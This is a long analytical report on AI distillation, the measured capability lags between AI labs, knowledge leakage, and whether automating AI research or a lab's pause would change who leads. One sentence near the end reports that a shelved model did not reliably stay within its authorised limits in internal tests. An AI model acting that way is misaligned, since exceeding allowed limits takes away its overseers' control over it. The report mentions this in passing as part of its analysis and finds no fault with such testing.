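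The same report says that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI. Z.AI had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of the safeguards, according to one person. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that such measures should mainly affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on computing should affect the pretraining behind flagships. By that reasoning, the safeguards should have affected Z.AI's intermediate model more than its flagship, but Z.AI released the intermediate GLM-5.4 in November while the flagship was late. A shortage of chips may therefore explain more of the delay than the source suggested. The new American rule on overseas computing is unlikely to have caused the missed date, since it took effect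 only on 19 November.

Rivals also can't distill a model until the leading lab lets outsiders use it. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That was quick, but the model had been available inside Anthropic before its release, and MiniMax still had to train its own model on the outputs.

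### What labs and governments have done

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Anthropic says distillers got around this with false accounts and resellers. Since February 2026 it has reported tighter identity checks, tools that look for coordinated requests, and exchanges of technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies. OpenAI says it has disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and it linked the attempt partly to people associated with Moonshot.

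The American government has mostly warned and threatened. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that abilities built on distillation might not last as detection improved. In June Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. The same month an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

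American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions would be "on the table" if it amounted to theft. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. In September the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies.

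Under the strictest measure so far, in force since 19 November, the Commerce Department requires licences for overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Guidance of 1 December gives operators that already provide such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Anthropic argued in February that chip limits also restrict distillation, because collecting and using outputs at scale takes advanced chips. Training a large student model does require them, but the published experiments needed comparatively little hardware. The teacher's owner also pays for the computing that produces the answers, and recovers that cost only if the customer pays in full.

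## What the measured gaps between labs show

If safeguards against distillation and limits on chips hold followers back, their test scores should fall further behind the leaders'. Outsiders can check this because testers put the same questions to almost every model that labs release. The scores since 2023 show gaps of a few months that have changed little, but the scores are much less useful for explaining why the gaps are so small.

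### Who has held the lead

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests). Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

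These leads belong to individual models, and a lab's new model often replaces one of its own. OpenAI's o1, for example, replaced the company's o1-mini, so OpenAI led for more than six months in a row. On the scores behind Epoch's count, an OpenAI model led for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took the lead twice, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and lost it after about three weeks each time. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

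Many of these changes are too small to mean much. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 2 points in seven weeks, while Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June, is 12 points wide, from 158 to 170. In May 2026, Epoch scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro above every earlier model, but by July, after Epoch had recalculated the index with new results, it was behind two older ones.

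Release schedules also change which lab appears to lead. Suppose one lab is always six weeks behind another in development, each releases a model every four months, and their releases are two months apart. When the follower releases, the leader's public model is two months old, so the follower's new model is about two weeks ahead of it. The labs swap first place every two months, although the follower remains six weeks behind in development.

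### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs with far less compute than the American leaders, so comparing them with closed models is a rough way to compare followers with leaders. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 index points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

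The lag in months depends heavily on how it is counted. For each day, Edwards and Emberson take the best open-weight model available and find the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculate the index many times on resampled results, and treat an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if they require a higher score outright. Dividing the 8-point gap by the 14-point annual trend gives almost seven months.

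Others count the lag from an earlier date than Epoch does. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) counts from the day the first closed model reached the open model's score on Artificial Analysis's index. If an open-weight model had matched GPT-4 on the day Claude 3 Opus came out, its lag would have been about zero by Epoch's rule and 352 days by yaroslavvb's.

Comparisons that use other tests or other groups of models mostly give longer lags:

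- Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch's index by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
- On Epoch's own test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open-weight lag at about seven months.
- On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview after four months, but did not fully catch up.

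In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag on hacking skills. AISI gave two Chinese models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

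AISI also tests models on simulated networks that they must attack from start to finish. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline estimate is therefore a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

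The headline overstates how well DeepSeek did. On the 32-step attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the open-weight gap at four to eight months, using outside data on general capability.

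### Models that outsiders can't test

All these measurements compare released models. If a leading lab finishes a model and waits three months to release it, while its follower releases at once, a true lag of seven months looks like four. Leading labs hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch gives this as one of two reasons its estimate may be too low. The other is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers focus training more on the public ones.

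A lag in months also reacts slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the leader releases a model far better than anything before it. Epoch measures the lag from the last date on which the open-weight model was level with the leader, and the new release doesn't change that date. The gap in points jumps at once, but the lag grows by only one day per day.

Something similar may have happened in hacking. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps since it began testing, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before the jumps, so its four-month lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model would take to match the newer ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, but The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive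 hacking tasks, and that distillation may explain why. That would fit the experiments in which student models learned easy problems from their teachers much better than hard ones.

### How quickly an old capability gets cheaper

A lag in months also leaves out what the follower spent. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less training compute it takes each year to match an earlier result. The analysis is by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

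The team scored models from 2023 to 2025 on Artificial Analysis's index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and set thresholds five points apart. For each threshold, it identified the models that had reached it with less training compute, by Epoch's estimates, than any earlier model. It then fitted a line through these models and used the slope as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the threshold.

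The results ranged from a twofold fall per year at one threshold to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward thresholds with better data was 57-fold. MIRI's best guess, which also draws on earlier research, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The 30,000-fold figure shows how one compute-heavy model can distort the method. xAI's Grok 3, the first model over that threshold, used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less, and nobody thinks training methods improved that much in a week. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the results. When MIRI removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew that criticism and agreed that catch-up is much faster than threefold a year.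 He still thinks the method overstates the rate, because newer models train more on the benchmarks and do more reasoning when they answer.

In September 2025, DeepSeek scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index with 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Along with its estimate, MIRI forecast that within a year some model would score 65 with a twentieth as many. Shah, taking the same data at face value, forecast about a thirteenth. The year has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since made its index much harder. Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, scored only 60 in June 2026, so checking the forecasts would require the old version of the index.

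MIRI distinguishes catch-up from frontier progress, which is how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. Catch-up can be faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can distil earlier models. The catch-up rate is about seven times the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, which is threefold a year. But that estimate covers only pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so the difference between catch-up and frontier progress may not explain the whole gap.

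On the usual measure, a 20-fold fall in compute would count as 20-fold growth in A. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 2.7 instead of 1. That estimate would be too high to the extent that the gain comes from distillation, which adds little to the knowledge that research builds on.

The estimate also gives equal weight to a lab that reproduces its own earlier capability with less compute and one that reproduces a rival's. To check the estimate, MIRI compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and took about a tenth of the compute.

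### What each view predicts

The shared-stock view predicts small, stable gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they have the same methods and similar amounts of compute, so the lead depends mostly on who finished training last. But the private-stock view predicts much the same for labs with similar inputs, which stay the same number of months apart. The jumps in hacking skill in April 2026 also fit both views. Two rivals made them in the same month, too close together for either to have copied the other's release. They may have shared the ideas behind the jumps, or each may have found them with similar resources.

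Labs with unequal compute, such as Anthropic and Z.AI, are a better test. Epoch's spending figures suggest at least a tenfold difference, so suppose that Anthropic had ten times Z.AI's compute both for its final training runs and for research. At 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, the two views predict these gaps:

- **Shared stock:** both labs have the same efficiency, and ten times the compute is worth 15 points.
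- **Private stocks, with r = 1:** ten times the research effort also makes Anthropic ten times as efficient. The difference in effective compute is 100-fold, or 30 points.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Z.AI released GLM-5.2 a week later. They score 161.0 and 152.7 on Epoch's index, a gap of 8.3 points.

This is strong evidence against fully private stocks, because only very large errors in the inputs could reduce a predicted gap of 30 points to the measured 8. But it doesn't confirm a shared stock, since the measured gap is also about half of what equal methods would produce. Distillation, training towards benchmarks and unreleased models at Anthropic could each account for part of the shortfall. Fable 5 may also have used less than ten times the compute of GLM-5.2, because Anthropic spends much of its compute on serving customers.

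The partial-leakage equation can also produce an 8-point gap, but only if the follower gets extra help that doesn't come from the leader's methods. With leaks alone, the follower's efficiency approaches the leader's but never passes it.

### Why compute and scores can't settle it

Epoch publishes estimates of training compute for some models, so it is possible to divide compute out and see whose methods look best. If the score depends on effective compute, then

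A_1/A_2 = (compute of model 2/compute of model 1) × exp((score 1 − score 2)/6.5)

Four models released within about a month of each other in 2025 give these results, from the scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 data:

| Model | Lab | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Score | Apparent efficiency, GPT-5 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 500 | 147.4 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 66 | 150.0 | 1 |
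| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 | 140.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8 | 145.8 | 7.2 |

Alibaba looks seven times as efficient as OpenAI, and OpenAI about 11 times as efficient as xAI. These gaps fit neither view. On the shared-stock view, the last column should be close to 1 for every lab. If the leader had better private methods, GPT-5 should be at the top.

The calculation is flawed. It makes gpt-oss-120b look over three times as efficient as GPT-5, although OpenAI released them two days apart and so drew on the same stock of ideas for both. Small models may get much of their ability from larger ones, or extra compute may add less to the score than the formula assumes. Either would also raise the apparent efficiency of Alibaba's Qwen3. Its advantage shrinks to about twofold against gpt-oss-120b, which used almost the same compute, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap.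 Epoch also labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

A better comparison would match models of similar size from different labs, all trained without any other model's outputs. Few labs release such models. The nearest published attempt is Mertens and colleagues' work on "secret sauce", but their company effect does not separate a lab's ideas from its teacher models and datasets.

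### What it costs to match a result

The cost of matching a result would distinguish the views better than the time it takes. If know-how is private, a follower has to repeat the leader's research, so it should spend about as much on experiments as the leader did. If methods are shared, it should pay for little more than the final training run.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as GPT-5. It came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and used roughly a seventh of the compute in its final training run. That works out to a 15-fold fall per year in the compute needed to reach that score, close to MIRI's median. AISI found that V4-Pro also cost much less to run, at $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models always solved. But those are list prices, which include whatever profit each company makes.

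None of these numbers includes experiments, failed runs, staff or purchased data, the costs on which the two views disagree. Nobody outside the companies knows how much DeepSeek spent on research before V4-Pro or OpenAI before GPT-5. Mansfield could compare the costs of imitation and innovation because firms gave him both figures for each product. An equivalent study of AI would need the full cost to one lab of reaching a given score first and the full cost to another of matching it. It would also need to record which outputs of rival models the follower had used, since distillation lowers the follower's costs without transferring any methods.

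### Jumps after a publication or a hire

If a lab lacks an idea that its rivals have, its scores should jump soon after someone publishes the idea or the lab hires a person who knows it. Neither event should affect the scores of a lab that already had the idea. No published study appears to have tested this on AI labs.

The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, is the obvious case for testing whether publication helps other labs catch up. Open-weight models became better at reasoning that year, but AISI still measured a lag of six to ten months for those released between January and September, and the lag narrowed only later. Averages over several months are too coarse to show whether publication helped. A test would also have to compare labs that used the recipe with labs that had already found something like it.

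The index may be too noisy to show the effect of a single idea. An idea equivalent to 1.2 times the compute adds about 1.2 points, and Amodei says labs regularly find ideas of this size. An idea equivalent to twice the compute adds 4.5 points, which is less than half the width of the confidence interval around a typical recent model's score. Researchers could see the effect of one idea only if it were equivalent to several times the compute, or if they could average over many similar events. Tests of one skill might work better, because a new training method for a skill such as mathematics should raise scores on that skill first.

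Meta is the most suggestive case of a lab catching up by hiring. In mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, it set up a new lab and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scores 154.6 on Epoch's index, about level with OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. That is a short lag for a lab less than a year old, but Meta also had more compute than almost any other company, so it might have caught up even with different staff. A lab that hired similar people but lacked that compute would be a much better comparison.

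## Whether automated research would let one lab pull ahead

Meta caught up while the leading labs were improving at a fairly steady pace. If one lab automated its research, its pace would jump, and how far the others fell behind would depend largely on how much of its new work reached them.

### One scenario on three views

Suppose four labs have the same compute, the same research effort and the same algorithmic efficiency, which triples every year. One of them automates its research, which immediately multiplies its research effort by five. From then on its effort grows in step with its efficiency, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Effort at the other three labs keeps tripling every year. To keep the arithmetic simple, lambda is 1 and phi is 0, so r is 1, and chips are not a bottleneck.

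The three views then differ only in f, the fraction of other labs' effort that helps a lab immediately. For partial leakage, the table uses one third, the figure that fits Irwin and Klenow's results for memory chips. At that value, half of each lab's progress comes from its own staff and half from its three rivals combined.

| | Shared stock (f = 1) | Partial leakage (f = 1/3) | Private stocks (f = 0) |
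|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace on the first day | 2 times the old pace | 3 times | 5 times |
| Followers' pace on the first day | 2 times | 1.7 times | unchanged |
| Leader's efficiency after a year (start = 1) | 6.8 | 20 | 243 |
| Followers' efficiency after a year | 6.8 | 8.6 | 3 |
| Efficiency gap after a year | 1 | 2.3 | 81 |
| Time lead after a year | none | 4 months | 4 years |
| What followers gain from the leader's automation | 2.3 times the efficiency they would have had | 2.9 times | nothing |

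With private stocks, the four-year lead depends on the followers never automating. A follower that automated three months after the leader would stay about two and a half months behind from then on, with an efficiency gap of 3. The private-stock view therefore predicts a runaway lead only if something other than time, such as a shortage of chips, keeps rivals from automating.

After a year, followers are better off with partial leakage than with a fully shared stock. All three columns start from the same past growth. If labs got little from each other while growing that fast, each must have got more from its own researchers, so multiplying one lab's effort by five has a larger effect. After about six months in this example, followers gain more from a third of that larger effect than from all of the smaller one.

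The gap of 2.3 is on the low side because the leaks have no delay. In the earlier example, with a fixed four-month delay and a tenfold speed-up, the gap reached 39.

### How much of a lab's progress comes from outside

The first row of the table is easy to calculate for any lab. If a share o of its progress comes from outside, and automation makes its inside research m times as fast, its new pace is

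(1 − o) × m + o

If a lab gets half of its yearly software gain from outside, speeding up its inside research fivefold triples its progress (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3). The last column below shows the result if the lab also loses its outside ideas, for example because its rivals stop publishing.

| Share of progress from outside | Inside research 5 times as fast | Inside research 25 times as fast | 5 times as fast, but no more outside ideas |
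|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2 | 7 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Forethought assumes that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If those figures apply only to a lab's own research, and half of its progress comes from outside, the median falls to 4.5 and the range becomes 1.5 to 16.5.

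The formula separates inside and outside ideas, but they overlap. A lab whose AI researchers work five times as fast will find some of its rivals' ideas before the rivals do, so losing access to outside ideas would slow it less than the last column suggests. The choice of m is a bigger problem, because a lab that reports five times as much research labour may not be doing research five times as fast. Under Forethought's square-root formula for scarce chips, five times the labour gives 2.2 times the research, and a lab that gets half of its ideas from outside progresses only 1.6 times as fast.

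AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. In one model, Cunningham and colleagues divide a lab's algorithms into two groups, and AI helps to improve only one. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2

If both groups start equal and AI improves the second without limit, A can at most double. If each lab's stock of knowledge is private, that would put the leader about eight months of ordinary progress ahead, and then its faster progress would stall. The authors expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures.

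They also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in capability and power. That is plausible, but their equations can't show it because they include only one stock of ideas.

### Why automation might plug leaks

In the calculations so far, automation changes how fast the leader finds ideas but not what fraction of them leaks. It might change that fraction too.

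Many leaks depend on people, and automated research involves fewer people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. One employee had written no code for about five months. An engineer who only directs and reviews the work probably remembers less of it than one who wrote it, and so has less to take to a rival.

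Another employee said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, but now take many of these requests to Claude. The employee regretted the loss of contact. These favours also taught people about work outside their own projects, so when there are fewer of them, fewer people at a lab probably know any given method.

However, people at Anthropic still choose the problems and review so much code that reviewing has become a bottleneck. A rival may care less about the code than about which direction the leader chose and whether it worked, and a departing researcher would still know that. The number of people who know a result should fall much further once AI systems also choose the experiments.

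A lab can also keep its best models private, so that rivals cannot distil them or use them in their own research. This would matter more than it does now if one of those models did most of the lab's research.

### Why automation might open new leaks

In their 2017 paper on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones suggested that AI might help firms reverse-engineer and imitate their competitors' technology. They thought a moderate threat of imitation could push firms to innovate to stay ahead, but too strong a threat would discourage innovation.

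Today's AI systems may be better suited to copying than to discovery. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making some training code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, its best model made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was.

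Choosing what to do is harder for the models. Anthropic asked models what they would have done at 129 moments when its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

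A follower that knows what the leader has achieved already has a goal and needs to find a way to reach it, which is the part of research that AI does best. Partial automation might therefore help followers more than the leader, if followers have access to models of similar quality. This advantage would shrink as AI systems got better at choosing problems, and it would disappear if the leader kept its best models to itself.

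Published work has also become easier to reproduce. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. These scores are weak evidence of how quickly a rival could copy an unpublished method, because it would have neither the code nor the data.

Rivals' AI researchers may also find the same ideas without any leak. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and that leaks and its own search each deliver a given idea at a rate of 0.125 a month. If the leader plugs every leak and the follower's search stays the same, the lag doubles to eight months. If the follower's search also becomes five times as fast, the lag falls to 1.6 months. The efficiency gap still widens from a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, because the leader, also five times as fast, makes more progress in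 1.6 months than it used to make in four.

Automated research might make stealing from the leading lab more rewarding. Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, including which experiments failed, while AI researchers leave logs of what they tried, which a thief can copy. A thief who copies the model's weights also gets the AI researcher itself. If each lab's knowledge is otherwise private, a thief with as much compute as the leader can then follow the leader's path, behind by only the time it took to steal the files and start using them. A thief with less compute would fall further behind from there.

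Automation therefore replaces many small leaks through people with a few large ones through files and models. A lab that guards its files well leaks less than before, but it may lose most of its lead in a day if its security fails once. An average leakage rate describes this badly, since a steady trickle and a single theft could produce the same average.

### What researchers expect labs to do

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable AI for internal use. In the detailed results, however, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer about AI that can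 do research expected labs to keep it internal. A fifth expected public release, and the rest expected a mixture or thought it would depend on the company or on government.

The most common reason for secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned scarce compute, because chips serving customers can't be used for research. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' pay. If so, a lab would keep its best model busy on its own research even if it didn't mind rivals using it. The risk that others would misuse or copy the model came up in six interviews. One participant expected labs to train a large model, keep it private, and sell smaller ones distilled from it.

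The most common reason interviewees gave for release was money, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because labs must show investors growing revenue to raise tens of billions of dollars. In seven interviews, researchers thought governments might step in.

Only three of the 25 researchers argued that labs would lose their advantage whatever they did, through staff moves, espionage and rivals making the same discoveries. The other 22 didn't necessarily reject this argument, since Field and colleagues counted only the reasons people happened to give. Six researchers worried that automated research would concentrate power, for instance because nobody could catch up with whoever automated it first.

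The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Participants predicted what labs would choose to do, not how much would leak, so their answers are more relevant to distillation than to staff moves or theft.

### What AI 2027 and its successor assume

The best-known scenario in which one lab automates first is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, and assumes that its competitors are three to nine months behind. The forecast of how quickly OpenBrain's AI would improve is in a companion paper by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume no growth in training compute and estimate how much AI would speed up the leading project's software progress at each stage:

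| Stage | OpenBrain reaches it | Speed-up of software progress | Years to the next stage for humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 |
| AI matches the best human AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 |
| AI is vastly better at AI research | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 |
| AI is vastly better at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

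On the private-stock view, rivals go through the same stages three to nine months later. When OpenBrain reaches the last stage, a rival nine months behind has only just developed an AI that matches the best coder. A rival three months behind has had an AI that matches the best researcher for about a month, and would still need at least 95 years of human research to catch up. By these estimates, even a three-month lead would be very large.

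Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast also applies a single project's speed-up to the time all of humanity would need for each stage without AI's help. This is right only if other labs' ideas hardly matter or if those labs speed up equally. If half of the project's progress came from outside and stayed at the human pace, the overall speed-up would be 3 rather than 5 at the first stage, and 13 rather than 25 at the second. Getting from the first to the second would then take about eight and a half months instead of five, using their central estimate that it would take humans four years without AI's help.

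The outside share thus slows the scenario without preventing it. It also makes a single project less likely to go through all the stages alone, because rivals three months behind would have more time to automate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. In December 2025 they referred readers to a replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which software efficiency follows Jones's equation. Research effort in this model is the company's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, multiplied by the number of experiments it can run. AI systems replace the human researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average taste of the researchers who remain.

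In the model, all the research effort belongs to one company, and the equation has no term for ideas from rivals. The results are sensitive to how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024. If part of that growth came from other labs, the model would at first overestimate how quickly the company could progress by itself.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. The AI 2027 scenario had AI matching the best coder in March 2027. In April 2026, the group forecast when a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, compared with late 2029 and early 2032 three months earlier. The group thought that events were moving about 65% as fast as in AI 2027.

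A lab's lead depends more on how long the transition takes than on when it starts. The 2025 forecast put the time from the first stage to the last at about a year. Kokotajlo expected about a year and a half and Lifland about two years when they released the new model. At that speed, a rival nine months behind would be well into the transition before the leader finished it.

### What labs have reported so far

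No lab has reported that AI does all of its research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure may depend on what those models classify as leading. But rating errors alone would not easily explain so steep a rise unless the errors also grew.

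The same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up in its progress. In a March 2026 survey, its staff had reported a much larger, fourfold gain, which Anthropic thought somewhat too high. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

A lab can produce several times as much work without doubling its pace of progress, because some of the extra code goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, and researchers who code faster still have to wait for experiments and reviews. The overall pace also understates how much a lab's own research has sped up, since some of its progress comes from outside. If half of Anthropic's progress came from outside and its overall pace had not quite doubled, its own research could already be nearly three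 times as fast.

OpenAI is also automating its research. The share of its research compute used for AI coding rose a hundredfold over roughly the same months that Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose. If several labs automate gradually and at about the same time, the leader is only ever a few months ahead in automation. Among the top few companies, one automated lab may never compete against rivals that still rely on human researchers, though this could still happen between those companies and a lab with a tenth of their compute.

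Experts surveyed before these reports thought a large acceleration unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave an 8% chance.

In 2026 labs also withheld or restricted some of their best models, though mostly for safety reasons. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but, according to Axios, limited its full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Although these cases don't show that OpenAI was hoarding research ability, rivals can't distil a shelved model, and the lab that shelved it may still be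 able to use it internally.

### If the leader pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and in late September the Associated Press reported that it had paused the training of its latest models. How much such a pause hurts the leader and slows everyone else depends on where the rivals get their ideas.

The table returns to the four labs and shows how much the three followers slow down if the leader stops all research.

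| When the leader stops | Shared stock | Partial leakage (f = 1/3) | Private stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it automates | 25% slower | 17% slower | no change |
| On the day it automates | 63% slower | 50% slower | no change |
| After a year of automation | 79% slower | 87% slower | no change |

Unless each lab keeps its ideas private, a pause by a leading lab that has automated its research slows the whole field far more than a pause by the same lab would have a year earlier. This is because the other labs now depend on the leader for most of their new ideas.

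The leader's lead also lasts longer than its size suggests. With partial leakage, the followers are four months behind after a year, but that lag assumes they can keep learning from the leader's new discoveries. If the leader stops research and takes in nothing from outside, they need about 19 months to catch up. If it keeps learning from their work during the pause, they need about 27. With private stocks of knowledge, the followers lose nothing when the leader stops, but they still need four years to catch up. With a shared stock, the leader has no lead in methods to lose and can keep using everything the others find, so a pause mainly delays its models and loses it sales.

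These long catch-up times assume that the followers don't automate. If a rival has already automated and knowledge stocks are private, the leader loses a month of its lead for each month it pauses, so a three-month pause would let the closest rival in AI 2027's scenario catch up. If some knowledge leaks, the pause would slow the rival too, and the leader would lose less than a month for each month it paused.

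A pause may not stop all research either. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, so its human researchers could presumably continue. If the automated leader in the example switched off its AI researchers on the first day but kept its human ones, the followers would slow by 50% with a shared stock and by 40% with partial leakage, instead of 63% and 50%.

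Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one, because it would mainly change which lab leads. That is true if each lab's stock of knowledge is private and rivals are close behind. If ideas leak, a pause by the only lab that has automated its research would also slow its rivals by half or more, until one of them automated too.

Coordination would therefore matter most if automation spreads quickly. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. If each lab's know-how is private, every lab close enough to take the lead would have to join the pause, because stopping one doesn't slow the others. If ideas are shared, stopping the labs that do most of the research would slow every lab, including those that refused to join. But each lab would also be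 tempted to pause its own research and rely on the others' ideas.
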